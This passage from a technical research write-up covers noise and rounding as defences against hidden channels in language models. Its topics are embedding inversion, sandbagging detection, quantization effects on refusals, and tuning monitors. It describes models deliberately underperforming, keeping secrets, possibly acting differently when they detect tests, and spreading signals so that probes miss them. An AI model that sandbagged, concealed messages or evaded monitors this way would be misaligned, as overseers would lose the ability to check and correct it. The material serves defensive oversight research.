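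These were tiny networks with a channel built for them, and nobody was monitoring it. Still, the result is what we would expect from Shannon's formula, since a sender can make up for noise by raising the power of the signal. An operator who adds noise throughout training should therefore expect the surviving signals to be strong and easy to separate. Noise added only after training affects a code that hasn't adapted to it. A noise level chosen by testing a model with nothing to hide may also be too low for a model with a strong incentive to hide information.

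### Noise on text embeddings

Embeddings provide the clearest measurements of how noise affects wanted and unwanted uses of the same numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs a text from its embedding. It guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target and corrects the guess, up to 50 times. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Adding noise of 0.01 to each entry of the embeddings reduced search quality by only 2%, but it cut Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches, to 13% of its value without noise.

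In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced that trend and found that rounding to 8 bits also worked. On one collection of texts, the BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while the search score stayed at 0.281. On another, the BLEU score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. But Wanger's measurements in vector databases showed that 8-bit rounding hardly changes an embedding, so most of the information must still be there. Much of the drop probably occurs because Vec2Text is sensitive to small changes in the embedding.

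Later attacks support that reading. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) kept working at noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01, and failed only when the noise had also made the embeddings useless for search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why Vec2Text fails where other methods don't. Vec2Text compares a noisy target with a noisy embedding of its own guess, so the comparison includes two sets of noise. For 768 entries and noise of 0.01, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one set. As the guess improves, the real difference between the embeddings shrinks, and Vec2Text's corrections increasingly respond to noise.

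Wang and colleagues therefore remove noise first. Their difficulty was that the attacker never sees a clean embedding to learn from. They solved it with a formula from statistics that estimates a denoiser's error from noisy data alone:

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i} - d\sigma^2$$

Here $y$ is the noisy embedding, $h(y)$ the denoised version, $d$ the number of entries and $\sigma$ the noise level. A denoiser that does nothing has $h(y) = y$. The first term is then zero, each derivative is 1, and the total is $d\sigma^2$, which is the average squared size of the noise. To do better, the denoiser has to stay near its input without following every fluctuation. This is possible because real embeddings occupy only a small part of the space, and noise mostly pushes them out of that part.

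With this step added, reconstruction scored about 2.5 times as high on BLEU as Vec2Text did on the same noisy embeddings. The attacker needs to know the noise level, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

A decoder trained on clean hidden states may fail on noisy ones even when the message is still readable, so training the decoder on noisy states is a better way to measure what the noise removes.

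### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Researchers have also used noise to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. Deliberate failure may depend on a more delicate mechanism than the skill it hides. If so, a little noise in the weights might break that mechanism before it damages the skill, and the model's score would go up. In tests in 2024, this sometimes happened.

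*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried it on models that the researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. They tested a range of noise levels and calculated

$$\xi = \frac{\text{best accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at its best noise level has a $\xi$ of 1.25. The average $\xi$ was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much for $\xi$ to identify the underperforming models. Chance alone is likely to raise $\xi$ somewhat, because the formula uses the best of several noisy scores. Models that were only instructed to underperform typically reached about 2, so a test that works on them may fail on models trained to underperform.

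Adding noise to the hidden states has also had mixed results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested different layers and noise strengths on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret, and the noisy responses didn't significantly help an auditor discover any of the secrets. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports some successes, but notes that noise usually makes models generate incorrect information too. If a model performs better or makes a surprising confession under noise, that is therefore a reason to investigate further, but seeing neither is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

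A model may also be able to detect this kind of test. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to the states of one sentence in a prompt and asked eight models which sentence it was. All eight were at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%. When shown a single clean sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in the test range, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. If an operator adds noise only during tests, a model could in principle behave differently when it detects the noise. Adding the same noise in deployment removes that clue.

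### What low precision costs now

The protection rounding gives depends on which numbers the operator rounds. Rounding the weights leaves the hidden states in their usual format, so it hardly limits what those states can carry. Rounding activations usually means rounding the copies that enter each layer's multiplications, while the residual stream keeps its finer digits. A faint message is then rounded each time a layer uses it, but the original stays in the stream. Rounding the cache affects only what passes from one token to later ones, or from one agent to another.

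Developers can now train models with most multiplications in 4 bits and lose little accuracy. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters this way on up to a trillion tokens, using NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4 (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026). They had to keep selected layers in high precision to recover accuracy at that scale, and the defence doesn't cover those layers. Huawei's *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares three 4-bit formats and reports relative losses of 1.55%, 1.79% and, for NVFP4, 2.00%. NVFP4 training also broke down without an extra scale factor for each tensor (a whole array of numbers, such as a layer's weights).

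The accuracy a finished model loses at lower precision varies from task to task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The cache results in the table below come from *UltraQuant* (2026), which presents a 4-bit method, and *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (2026), which measures how far accuracy falls at very low precision.

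| What is in low precision | Model | Test | 16-bit score | Low-precision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, 4-bit | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 85.8 | 82.0 |
| The model, 4-bit | Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 57.7 | 56.4 |
| Cache, 8-bit | MiniMax M2.5 | Science questions | 83.84 | 83.33 |
| Cache, 4-bit | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Finding details in long texts | 99.38 | 99.38 |
| Cache, 4-bit | MiniMax M2.5 | Finding details in long texts | 74.03 | 67.08 |
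| Cache, 1-bit | Llama-3.1-8B | Finding details in long texts | 84.2 | 47.8 |

The method of reducing precision matters as much as the number of bits. In *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026), one 4-bit cache method stayed within a point of the 16-bit average, while another lost up to 8.5 points. On a model with 770 billion parameters, the better method stayed within 0.12 points of the 16-bit results on three tasks and cut the cache for a million tokens from about 90 to 34 gigabytes.

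Limiting precision can cause small losses on standard measures but large ones elsewhere. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) examines models that combine a cache with a running state, which they update at every token. Storing the running state in 8 bits barely changed how well the model predicted text, but it cut accuracy on school mathematics to 34.5%. Storing the cache in 4 bits left accuracy at 59.5%, with no measurable loss. The model stores the running state thousands of times during a long chain of reasoning, and the repeated rounding errors can disrupt that reasoning.

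The remedy in that work was error feedback, which adds each rounding error to the next value before rounding it. With error feedback, even a 6-bit state performed about as well as a 16-bit one. But error feedback also helps preserve faint messages. With a step of 0.1, a value that stays at 0.51 is rounded to 0.6 about once in ten times and to 0.5 otherwise, so the average is still about 0.51. An operator who wants rounding to limit a channel therefore can't assume that the most accurate low-precision method is also the safest.

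Coarser caches can damage safety behaviour too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested whether nine models still refused harmful requests. No single width was safe for all of them. Refusals collapsed at 8 bits in a Qwen model, but only at 2 bits in Gemma and Llama-3.1. As precision fell, models tended to refuse more harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones, so they were losing the ability to tell the two apart.

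### Choosing a level and testing it

An operator can start with a noise level well below the point where the model begins to fail, then raise it in steps. Levels from other models are a poor guide. Fornasiere and colleagues recorded the strongest noise at which each model still answered very easy questions with at least 95% accuracy. This limit ranged from 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, nearly a 70-fold difference. Performance on harder tasks will probably drop at lower noise levels. An operator can similarly try successively coarser rounding formats, but each format needs its own safety tests because quantization can trigger planted behaviour.

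At each level, the operator measures how much performance the model has lost, with separate scores for mathematics, long texts, refusals and whatever else the model is used for. A combined score can hide a large loss on a small benchmark. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), which rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits in models of up to 397 billion parameters, combines seven benchmarks in proportion to their number of questions, 15,461 in all. If the score on a 200-question benchmark fell by half, the combined score would drop by less than 1%. Small benchmarks are also imprecise, because at 80% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a loss of one point.

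The next step is to measure how much of a known signal survives. The operator picks a random direction and adds a small amount of it to each hidden state for a 1, or subtracts it for a 0, just before the noise or rounding. The bits are random and mean nothing, and the operator checks that they don't change the model's answers. A decoder, trained on states that have been through the defence, then tries to recover them. If it gets a fraction $p$ of the bits wrong, each state carries

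$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of this signal. Suppose the decoder is right 99% of the time without the defence and 60% with it. The signal's capacity has then fallen from 0.92 bits per state to 0.029, but 1,000 states could still deliver about 29 bits. The test needs plenty of states, since telling 51% from 50% with confidence takes over 20,000.

One test signal shows only what happens to signals like it, so the operator should vary its strength, spread it over both few and many entries, and try placing it in the overall scale and in the low-order digits. Low-precision formats often store a shared scale factor for each block of numbers, so they may leave a message in the overall scale almost intact. A hand-designed signal may also be easier to disrupt than one learned in training, much as the instructed underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* was easier to disrupt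 than the trained kind.

Noise added upstream of a monitor also affects the monitor's scores, so the alarm threshold needs resetting. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off above 2. The probe raises false alarms on 2.3% of honest answers and misses 16% of deceptive ones. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the scores, false alarms rise to 7.9% and misses to 24%. Raising the threshold to 2.83 brings false alarms back to 2.3%, but the probe now misses 45% of deceptive answers. It is therefore better to let the monitor read each state just before the operator adds noise. Noise from earlier layers will still reach the monitor, and a small amount of retraining may help with that.

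A known signal can also be used to check the monitor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors told each model to underperform and checked whether their deception probe's scores rose. For one model the scores didn't rise, so the auditors rightly ignored that probe. The operator can run the same check at every noise level, and go on to the next level only if the monitor still works and the losses are acceptable. The operator has to start again after changing the model, its number format or its cache method.

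### Strong signals in unread directions

How much noise and rounding degrade a signal depends on its strength, whether or not a monitor reads it. If a hidden state is either (3, 1) or (3, −1) and a probe reads only the first entry, the second entry carries one bit that the probe can't see. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves the second entry close to 1 or −1, so a later layer can still read it. Even with a standard deviation of 1, its sign would be right 84% of the time. But that much noise would damage every ordinary feature of the same strength just as much, and the model would stop working well long before the hidden bit disappeared.

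A strong signal can be faint in each entry. If the same message is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, it changes each one by only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, which is less than the noise and much less than the rounding step. But a layer that multiplies each entry by a weight of that size, with the right sign, and adds up the results recovers the full 1 or −1. Independent noise of 0.1 per entry adds only 0.1 to that sum. Comparing the noise with the change in a typical entry can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

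To counter such a signal, the operator has to find its direction and delete that component from the state, or train the monitor to read it. A good way to look for the signal is to probe the part of the state that the monitor's reconstruction leaves out, where a full-strength signal is much easier to find than a faint one.
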